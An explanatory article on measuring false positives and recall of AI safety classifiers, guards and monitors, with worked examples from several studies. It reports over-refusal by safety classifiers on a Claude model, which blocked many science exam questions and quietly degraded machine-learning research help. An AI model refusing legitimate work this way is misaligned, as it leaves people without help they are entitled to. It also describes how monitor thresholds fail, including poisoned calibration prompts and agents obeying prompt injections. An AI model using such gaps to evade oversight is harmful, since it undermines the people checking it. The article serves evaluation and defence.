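A guard can also get the highest F1 score on a benchmark by flagging almost everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 guards on 19 groups of benchmarks. On one of these, XSafety, the three guards with the highest F1 scores each flagged at least 97.5% of the benign prompts. Among the 31 guards that flagged less than 95% of the benign prompts, the best F1 score was 0.675.

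### Different classifiers with the same score

On a balanced test set, F1 equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR). Many combinations of recall and FPR therefore give the same value. For a score of 0.923, they all satisfy

recall = 6/7 × (1 + FPR)

The next table applies four of these combinations to a million messages, of which 20,000 are harmful.

| Recall | FPR | F1 on a balanced set | Harmful messages missed | Benign messages flagged |
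|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7% | 0% | 0.923 | 2,900 | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.923 | 2,000 | 49,000 |
| 96% | 12% | 0.923 | 800 | 117,600 |
| 100% | 16.7% | 0.923 | 0 | 163,000 |

The F1 score doesn't help a company choose between these classifiers. A company that sends flagged messages to human reviewers might be able to handle 49,000 harmless messages but not 163,000, while one worried about a rare but catastrophic request might prefer the last classifier.

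Accuracy, the share of all examples labelled correctly, has the same weakness. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 examples from seven public benchmarks, split nearly evenly between harmful and benign. Hu mainly illustrates opposite errors with Llama 3.1 8B, which flags most benign content, and OLMo 2 7B, which misses most harmful content. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-5.4 mini are a better example because their accuracy is almost equal, while the first two models also differ in accuracy.

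| Model | Accuracy | FPR | Harmful examples missed | F1, calculated from the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.67 |

Qwen2.5 32B flags about twice as much benign content as GPT-5.4 mini and misses less than half as much harmful content. Hu leaves both out of the main ranking, partly because each ran only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

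In the last two rows, OLMo has the higher accuracy, but Llama has the higher F1. Llama's F1 of 0.67 is the same as it would have scored by flagging every example.

### The effect of prevalence

Precision at any prevalence follows from recall and the FPR:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR]

In the table below, classifier A has 90% recall and a 5% FPR, and classifier B has 96% recall and a 12% FPR.

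| Harmful share | Precision of A | F1 of A | Precision of B | F1 of B | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.945 | 98.6% | 0.973 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.923 | 88.9% | 0.923 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.766 | 47.1% | 0.632 | 0.182 |
| 2% | 26.9% | 0.414 | 14.0% | 0.245 | 0.039 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.035 | 0.8% | 0.016 | 0.002 |

When 2% of traffic is harmful, nearly three quarters of classifier A's flags are wrong, even though its error rates are the same as on the balanced set. Classifier B has the higher F1 score when most examples are harmful, but A has the higher score when most are benign. At 90% harmful, a classifier that flags everything scores slightly higher than A.

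Precision measured on a test set can therefore differ greatly from precision in real use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety. A detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two collections where at least 82% of the items were positive. On a third, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%. Applying the formula above to the detector's recall and FPR gives a predicted precision of 17.7%.

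Prevalence can also make a safety classifier seem to improve when its error rates get worse. Oblakov and colleagues developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard meant mainly for Russian text. To test its robustness, they altered requests in several ways, including converting them to lower case.

| Requests | Harmful share | FPR | Harmful requests missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original requests | 7.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.889 |
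| Lower-case versions | 43% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 0.955 |

Both error rates are higher on the lower-case requests, but F1 is higher too because a much larger share of those requests is harmful. Comparing the FPRs is also misleading, because Oblakov and colleagues converted only about 450 of the 4,234 benign requests to lower case, and the guard had already flagged 5.3% of those in their original form. The overall FPR is only 1.6% because the other benign requests were easier, so there is no sign that lower case itself causes false positives.

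Choosing between classifiers also requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Hu compares models by the expected cost per message:

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the weight given to a missed harmful message relative to a false positive. With 10% of messages harmful and λ = 1, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison, at 0.142, but using no classifier would give a lower one, 0.100. With λ = 5, Qwen2.5 32B has the lowest weighted error of the six, at 0.211, compared with 0.500 for no classifier. When harmful messages are rare, a classifier with an FPR near 10% is worth running only if misses are much worse than false positives.

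### Averages of F1 scores

Papers often combine several F1 scores into one, and the word "average" can refer to quite different calculations.

| Average | Calculation | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled F1 | Add up the counts from all datasets, then calculate one F1 | Large datasets |
| Macro-F1 over classes | Average the F1 for harmful examples and the F1 for benign examples | Neither class, whatever its size |
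| Macro-F1 over categories | Calculate an F1 for each category of harm, then average | Small categories, which count as much as large ones |
| Equal-weight mean over benchmarks | Calculate an F1 for each benchmark, then average | Small benchmarks, which count as much as large ones |
| Geometric mean over benchmarks | Multiply n scores and take the nth root | Classifiers without a very low score anywhere |

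Unlike the F1 for the harmful class, macro-F1 counts true negatives, because it includes the F1 for the benign class, 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN). This can raise the score considerably when most examples are benign. On a set of 945 replies, 61 of them harmful, HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an F1 of 0.671 for the harmful class and a macro-F1 of 0.821. When a paper reports only "F1", the figure could be either one.

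A benign prompt has no category of harm, so an evaluator computing macro-F1 over categories has to decide which category each false positive counts towards. A high average can still hide a category in which the classifier fails.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a paper that states how it defines F1. It calculates F1 for the unsafe class on each of six agent benchmarks and takes the unweighted mean. It also gives the number of safe and unsafe runs in each benchmark, so readers can work out the score a classifier would get by flagging every run as unsafe.

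| Benchmark | Unsafe share | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of RePolicy | Best F1 among 19 other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 50.0% | 0.667 | 0.994 | 0.968 |
| R-Judge (a larger version) | 56.5% | 0.722 | 0.822 | 0.908 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 65.4% | 0.791 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| ASSEBench | 54.6% | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.829 |
| HINTBench | 82.2% | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| AgentHazard | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.937 |
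| Mean | | 0.798 | 0.882 | 0.842 |

A classifier that flagged every run as unsafe would have a higher mean F1 score than 16 of the 19 systems other than RePolicy. On OpenAgentSafety, it would score higher than all 19 and RePolicy. Those systems may still be good at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, as o3-mini is on R-Judge, but the F1 scores don't show whether they are.

AgentHazard has no safe runs, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so it cannot measure false positives. Precision on it is always 100%, which makes F1 higher than recall. Qwen3.6-Plus has an F1 of 0.544 on AgentHazard but a recall of only 37%. Leaving AgentHazard out lowers RePolicy's mean F1 to 0.859, still ahead of the next best system at 0.823. Pooling the runs from all six benchmarks, instead of averaging the six scores, would raise the F1 for flagging every run from 0.798 to 0.849, because AgentHazard supplies more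 than a third of the runs.

Oblakov and colleagues score a guard on each dataset by the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR, which, unlike F1, does not depend on prevalence. They combine the scores within each group of datasets with another harmonic mean, combine the 19 groups with a geometric mean, and rank guards by the result. A guard that flags every benign prompt in any one dataset gets an overall score of zero.

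The geometric mean penalises specialised tools just as heavily. Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, a detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, has an overall score of 0.0006, presumably because it misses most of the plain harmful requests in other groups. The measure still favours recall somewhat, since seven of the 19 groups contain no benign examples.

### What F1 does well

F1 became popular because accuracy has a worse fault. If 2% of messages are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but its F1 is 0. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that many correct negatives can keep accuracy high while a monitor misses much of the risk. F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out true negatives.

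F1 reflects both false positives and false negatives, and an evaluator can calculate it on a small balanced set without collecting the large benign majority found in real traffic. If one classifier has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another on the same test, it has the higher F1, whatever the prevalence. This makes F1 useful for quickly sorting many candidates, such as dozens of training runs compared on one dataset.

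A very high F1 score on a balanced test set means that both error rates are low. With a score of 0.98, recall is at least 96% and the false positive rate is at most 4.1%. A score of 0.80 is possible with recall as low as 67% or a false positive rate as high as 50%. These limits apply only to the kind of text in the test set, as Shire and Kim's detector showed.

*TRACE* (2026), a guard benchmark, calls F1 a reliable indicator of whether safety judgements are correct, but also defines the false positive rate and the false negative rate as separate measures. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for a specific linguistic setting, reports both F1 and the false positive rate because its developers found in deployment that false positives annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

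### Balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation and AUROC

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for replacing F1 when choosing a "judge", a classifier that measures how often a language model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in a share x of its replies, the judge will report a share of

y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's recall minus its false positive rate (FPR). With 90% recall and a 5% FPR, a true difference of 10 percentage points therefore appears as 8.5 points. This factor is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so both metrics rank judges in the same order.

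The main example in Collot and colleagues' paper has 1,000 replies, 83 of them violations. One judge catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless replies, while the other catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, but the second has a slightly higher F1, 0.47 to 0.45. Collot and colleagues call the second judge the wrong choice, and it is for comparing how often language models misbehave. But if the judge is used as a guard that blocks what it flags, the first stops 16 more violations and wrongly blocks 64 more harmless replies, so some companies would reasonably prefer the second.

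Balanced accuracy can hide many false positives. It is 0.925 for a classifier with 86% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, and also for one with 100% recall and a false positive rate of 15%. In a million messages with 20,000 harmful ones, the first would wrongly flag 9,800 and the second 147,000. Collot and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend also checking the error rates for each class.

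The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right, and is about 0 for guessing. Chicco and Jurman (2020) favour it over F1 and accuracy, arguing that only a classifier that does well on all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) gets a high MCC. The review *TRIAGE* notes that swapping the two classes leaves the MCC unchanged, and that the formula can be undefined when two of the counts are zero. This happens when a classifier flags everything.

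The following table gives each measure for classifiers A (90% recall, 5% FPR) and B (96% recall, 12% FPR).

| Measure | A, 50% harmful | B, 50% harmful | A, 2% harmful | B, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.414 | 0.245 |
| Macro-F1 over classes | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.694 | 0.590 |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.882 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.920 |
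| MCC | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.476 | 0.342 |

MCC falls when harmful messages are rare, so it reflects the loss of precision, but this also means that MCC values from tests with different prevalence are not comparable. MCC also doesn't show which error is more common. For example, on a balanced set, a classifier with 95% recall and a 10% FPR has the same MCC as A.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on a choice of threshold, but it does not describe how the classifier performs at the threshold in use. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an AUROC of 0.997 on the original Russian requests, but 69 of its 400 flags were wrong. A threshold can also stop working while the ranking stays good, so *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the FPR separately from AUROC when developers update the language model that a probe runs on. *The Matthews correlation coefficient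 (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure instead, but MCC is calculated at one threshold and does not show how a classifier would perform at another.

Authors can spare readers this choice by publishing the four counts for each dataset, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Readers can then calculate every measure in the table and estimate precision at the prevalence they expect in their own traffic. This would often take little extra work. Jiang and colleagues' evaluation software, for example, already saves the counts, although their main results table gives only F1.

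## Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The four counts describe a classifier at one threshold. If two developers choose their thresholds differently, one classifier may have higher recall only because it flags more. Evaluators can remove this difference by comparing how much harmful material each classifier catches at the same fixed FPR.

### Setting the threshold before the test

The procedure has four steps:

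1. Choose the highest FPR that the product can tolerate, such as 0.1%.
2. Run the classifier on benign calibration examples and find the threshold that flags that share of them.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. On separate test data, measure recall on the harmful examples and the FPR on the benign ones, and report both.

The FPR measured in step 4, called the realised FPR, will rarely equal the target. Part of the gap is sampling error in the calibration scores, and the rest comes from differences between the calibration text and the test text. Recall is hard to interpret without the realised FPR, because a classifier that exceeds its target FPR will usually catch more harmful examples too.

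Anthropic followed most of this procedure for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to extract information about weapons. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best probe. That probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, although all had the same false positive rate on WildChat.

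Anthropic departed from the procedure when it combined pairs of classifiers, by choosing each classifier's weight based on the results on the test attacks. This probably had little effect on the result for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well.

An evaluator distorts results more by picking a new threshold for every benchmark. Suppose a classifier's benign and harmful scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On benchmark A, the benign scores centre on 0 and the harmful ones on 3. On benchmark B, which has longer prompts, they centre on 1 and 4.

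| Thresholds | FPR on A | Recall on A | FPR on B | Recall on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately: 2.33 on A, 3.33 on B | 1% | 75% | 1% | 75% |
| Set on A and frozen at 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 9% | 95% |

With a separate threshold for each benchmark, the classifier looks equally good on both. A company using the classifier can't reproduce that result, because it has to choose one threshold before it knows what kind of text will arrive.

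Reporting the best F1 over all thresholds has the same fault, and the threshold that gives the best F1 also depends on prevalence. On benchmark A, that threshold gives an FPR of about 2% if 10% of the examples are harmful, and about 23% if 90% are.

### Reasoning helps accuracy and hurts recall at 1%

A language model that serves as a guard can give its verdict at once or write out its reasoning first. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, compares the two approaches at strict false positive rates on two tasks. The model either labels prompts and replies from public moderation sets as safe or unsafe, or detects hallucinations by checking whether an answer follows from the documents supplied with it.

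The study tested five ordinary Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1), a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on safety examples for the study, and two existing Llama models fine-tuned for hallucination detection. Each model's score was the probability it gave to "Unsafe" when choosing between "Safe" and "Unsafe". For the direct verdict, the models had to answer immediately, and inserting an empty reasoning section stopped the reasoning models from reasoning first.

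The table gives averages for the safety task. Accuracy is at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, direct | Recall at 1% FPR, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
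| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for five of the six models and lowered recall at 1% FPR for all six, though two of them lost only about 2 points. QwQ-32B showed the same pattern, with recall falling from 30.6% to 16.8%.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. As a model reasons, its score moves towards 0 or 1, even when its answer is wrong. For one harmless message, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Once wrong verdicts have the same near-certain scores as right ones, no threshold can remove the false positives without also removing most of the correct flags. On a set of replies to XSTest prompts, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 97.4% of the harmful replies at its default threshold, where its FPR was 17.9%, but none at an FPR of 1%.

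One exception is a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Its FPR on this set was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so there were few confident errors to lower its recall.

Chegini and colleagues also tried some remedies. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall on the COVID-19 set to 79.2%, but it requires running the model twice and does not always give the highest recall. For Qwen2.5 32B on the safety task, averaging gave a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for the direct verdict. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

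Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and recall was zero on several datasets. A model that uses only a few round numbers gives many examples the same score. If 5% of benign prompts get a 95, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so the FPR cannot be set to 1%.

The study describes no separate calibration data, so its recall figures probably rely on thresholds chosen on the test sets themselves. Thresholds fixed in advance would miss the 1% false positive target on some of those sets. Labelling errors also distort recall more at strict false positive rates. If 1% of the "benign" examples are really harmful and the classifier rightly gives them its highest scores, they use up the whole false positive allowance, and the threshold has to be so high that recall falls sharply.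 Both modes are scored against the same labels, though, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

### When the model under a probe changes

A threshold that worked in testing can also stop working if a developer replaces the language model under an activation probe but keeps the same probe and threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured this effect in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. They trained each probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold to the new model.

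Nine of the 18 tests mostly involved replacing a base model, which only continues text, with its instruction-following version. The FPR at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly involved updating models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a company with a chatbot would do. In this group, the FPR at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models processed the prompts, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference in results.

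The FPR rose most with Mistral 7B, from 1.01% for the base model to 15.12% for the instruct version, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe flagged far fewer benign prompts, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC was again almost unchanged (0.978 and 0.973), so a developer tracking only AUROC would have missed both problems.

The scores had moved much as they do between benchmarks A and B in the example above. When benign and harmful scores rise together, their ranking stays the same but more benign prompts score above the old threshold. The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. When Shire and Kim adjusted the old benign scores to have the new average and spread, they reproduced the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the average.

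Shire and Kim then compared ways to detect damaged thresholds, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. They counted a threshold as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check after the update | Damaged thresholds detected | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate the FPR from the average and spread of scores on stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
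| Count how many stored benign prompts the probe now flags | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The third check is the simplest, since a developer only has to keep the calibration prompts and rerun them. The fourth raises too many alarms because many score changes do no harm at the threshold.

Stored benign prompts can also be used to reset the threshold after an update. Doing so brought the FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels, but it does not restore recall lost in the update. For the Mistral base model, recall at an FPR of 1% was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

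The repair depends on the stored prompts being benign. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They were simulating sabotage, but accidentally labelling ten such prompts as benign would have the same effect.

A general benign set can miss harder cases. When the model was changed from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the FPR on ordinary benign test prompts rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. A developer who cares about hard negatives should keep some for this check and count them separately.

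### What counts as one alarm

Even a stable threshold needs a unit, because a monitor that gets several chances to raise an alarm can have a much higher FPR per task than per action. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the difference for agents. If a monitor has an FPR of p on each action and a safe task contains n actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

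when the errors are independent. At 5% per action, this gives 22.6% for five actions, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Correlated errors can bring the rate for ten actions down to 5% or push it up to 50%, so the rate per action does not determine the rate per task. An evaluator has to measure it on whole tasks.

Gao takes the highest score each safe unit receives and uses those maxima to set the threshold. The unit should be whatever leads to one review or one interruption for the operator. For an agent that retries failed tasks, the unit might be all attempts at a task together.

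Gao tested this stricter definition on AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received a tool result containing an injection, and predicted whether the agent would obey the injection. Each case consisted of ten attempts. A false alarm meant flagging at least one attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and a detection meant flagging at least one in which it obeyed the attacker.

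One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Other versions, with thresholds set for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases.

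The study had 38 positive cases, two fewer than its planned minimum of 40. It deliberately used ten attempts per case as a stress test, so its results don't estimate the outcome for an agent that runs once. They still show that an AUROC for single attempts reveals little about alarms for whole cases.

The monitors did better on prompts labelled by how much is at stake for the user. One that combined activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64.2% at the 5% setting. Its actual FPR was only 0.7%, because Gao had only 69 independent benign calibration examples and had to set the threshold at their highest score to be confident of staying below 5%. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall.

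A fourth benchmark, with web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent benign calibration tasks, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the FPR. Gao's procedure then sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its FPR is zero, but Gao does not count this as a success.

### What laboratories publish

Anthropic has published several false positive figures for its safeguards, and they do not all measure the same thing. In February 2025, it reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers increased Claude's refusal rate by 0.38% compared with Claude without them. The increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the figure means percentage points, it amounts to 19 conversations.

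The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper describes the same 0.38% as a refusal rate on production traffic and compares it with 0.05% for a new system. Anthropic's announcement calls this an 87% drop. But the paper also contains measurements for its own version of the older design:

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
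| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than 0.073%, but two intermediate systems refused even less. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. The first two systems in the table also show why a report should give the realised rate. Anthropic set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused almost twice as much as the other.

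The 0.05% figure covers everything the system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, some of which may have deserved refusal. Because harmful queries are rare, the figure is an approximate upper limit on the FPR. There is no matching recall figure. Anthropic measured robustness by the number of serious vulnerabilities testers found (one in about 198,000 attempts), which depends on the testers' skill as well as on the classifier.

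According to Business Today, a newer Anthropic monitor has Claude assess each conversation for possible harm immediately after replying. The assessment goes to a safety team's review system and doesn't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

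The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can differ greatly from recall. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the expensive classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. A monitor that catches 780 of the 1,000 flagged conversations could have found between 580 and 780 harmful ones. It could also have found any number of the 200 harmful conversations that the expensive classifier missed. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

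The same doubt applies to the FPR. If the expensive classifier's labels also determine which conversations are harmless, every harmful conversation that only the cheaper monitor flags counts as a false positive. To settle this, people would have to label a random sample of the conversations where the two disagree, and some where they agree.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows that a low average rate can coexist with heavy blocking in some fields. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. On benchmarks where the safety classifiers trigger, it scores about the same as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

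The classifiers soon affected independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When the evaluation company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. The score fell to 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

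The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the test. The same change in scoring lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader of that index could not have told how the model treated scientists' questions.

These rates were measured on exam questions, which few users send. Some of the refusals also may not have been errors by Anthropic's own standard. A developer may decide to block a broad area of biology at first because it can't yet separate the dangerous part reliably. A science student who gets no answer is affected either way, but an evaluator would need a published policy to count the refusal as a false positive.

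One safeguard, which reduced the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, drew particular criticism because it was invisible to the user. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the boundary between such work and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. Anthropic then switched to sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A commenter on the essay notes that the change brought many more false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. The commenter describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper.

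Such an account proves that false positives occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through, and people are more likely to write about a refusal than about an ordinary answer. The visible switch at least lets users notice and report errors. By September, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, false positives had improved since the launch, although Anthropic had widened the safety margin for cybersecurity as the model's abilities grew. To provide a rate, Anthropic would need to publish the share of benign sessions affected, preferably by field.

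### Choosing the rate

The tolerable FPR depends first on volume. A service with 10 million benign conversations a day would produce 100,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, and 5,000 at 0.05%. If its staff can review 1,000 conversations a day, the FPR has to be below 0.01% to leave them time for the real cases.

Anthropic had to run a large review of this kind after a setting switched off its biological weapons filters for contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the affected messages, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. At an FPR of 1%, a scan of 133 million chats would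 have wrongly flagged about 1.3 million, too many for people to read. Anthropic's scan flagged a manageable number, but the article doesn't give its recall, so the small number of flags doesn't show that the scan missed little.

The consequences of a flag matter as much as the number of flags. A wrong block stops someone's work, while a wrong entry in a review queue takes a reviewer a few minutes and may expose a private conversation. Switching to a weaker model falls between the two in severity. This is probably why Anthropic can accept an FPR of 1% for its self-assessment monitor but aims for a far lower rate for classifiers that refuse requests.

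Even a low false positive rate adds up for a frequent user. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless queries a month has a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal that month, if the errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, so most users would see no wrong refusals and a chemist might see several a day.

In a two-stage system, the first classifier can have a higher false positive rate because its flags alone do not block anyone. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which clears about 99% of that traffic.

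An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the system's recall is 85.5%. For an earlier two-stage system, Anthropic therefore reversed the usual procedure by setting the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks and accepting that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage. An evaluator should report recall and false positive rate for the whole system, along with the share of traffic that reaches the second stage.

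### Reporting more than one rate

Like F1, recall at a fixed FPR is a single number that can mislead, if the chosen rate suits one classifier. As an example, the table gives Qwen2.5 32B's average recall on the safety task in *Reasoning's Razor* at four FPR limits.

| FPR limit | Recall, direct verdict | Recall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| 3% | 54.4% | 44.9% |
| 5% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
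| 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The two modes show the same recall at a 15% false positive rate, but at 1% the direct verdict catches 50% more harmful examples than the other mode. A developer choosing between them needs the row whose false positive rate is closest to that of the intended use.

Tuning a classifier for a specific false positive rate (FPR) may work at one rate but not at another. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor to do well at FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its realised FPR dropped. A version trained for 5% had a recall of 57.4% at the 5% setting, compared with 71.9% for the original monitor.

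Two or three false positive rates (FPRs), chosen before the test, are usually enough. Rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% would cover the likely uses of a guard that might block users, review conversations or act as a first stage. Each row should give the threshold, the recall, the realised FPR and the number of benign examples used to measure it. Evaluators should leave out any row that the benchmark has too few benign prompts to support.

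## Results for each category and changes between versions

A classifier can gain recall at every false positive rate in such a table and still get much worse at detecting one kind of harm. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall in each category:

overall recall = sum of (category's share of the harmful examples × recall in the category)

The shares depend on how many examples of each kind the evaluator collected. They don't reflect how serious each kind of harm is.

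### An update that raises F1 and fails on self-harm

Suppose the 1,000 harmful prompts in the running example consist of 500 about violence, 300 about hate, 150 about fraud and 50 about self-harm. The old version of the classifier catches 90% of each. An update changes this as follows:

| Category | Prompts | Caught before | Caught after | Change in recall, in points | Effect on overall recall, in points |
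|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 500 | 450 (90%) | 475 (95%) | +5 | +2.5 |
| Hate | 300 | 270 (90%) | 282 (94%) | +4 | +1.2 |
| Fraud | 150 | 135 (90%) | 138 (92%) | +2 | +0.3 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) | −50 | −2.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 915 (91.5%) | | +1.5 |

F1 rises from 0.923 to 0.931, with 50 false positives in both versions. A developer who looked only at that score would release the update, although the classifier now misses 30 of the 50 self-harm prompts, up from five.

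Overall recall would fall if self-harm made up more than about 8% of the harmful prompts and the other categories stayed in the same proportions to one another. With 250 prompts in each category, recall would drop to 80.3% and F1 to 0.866.

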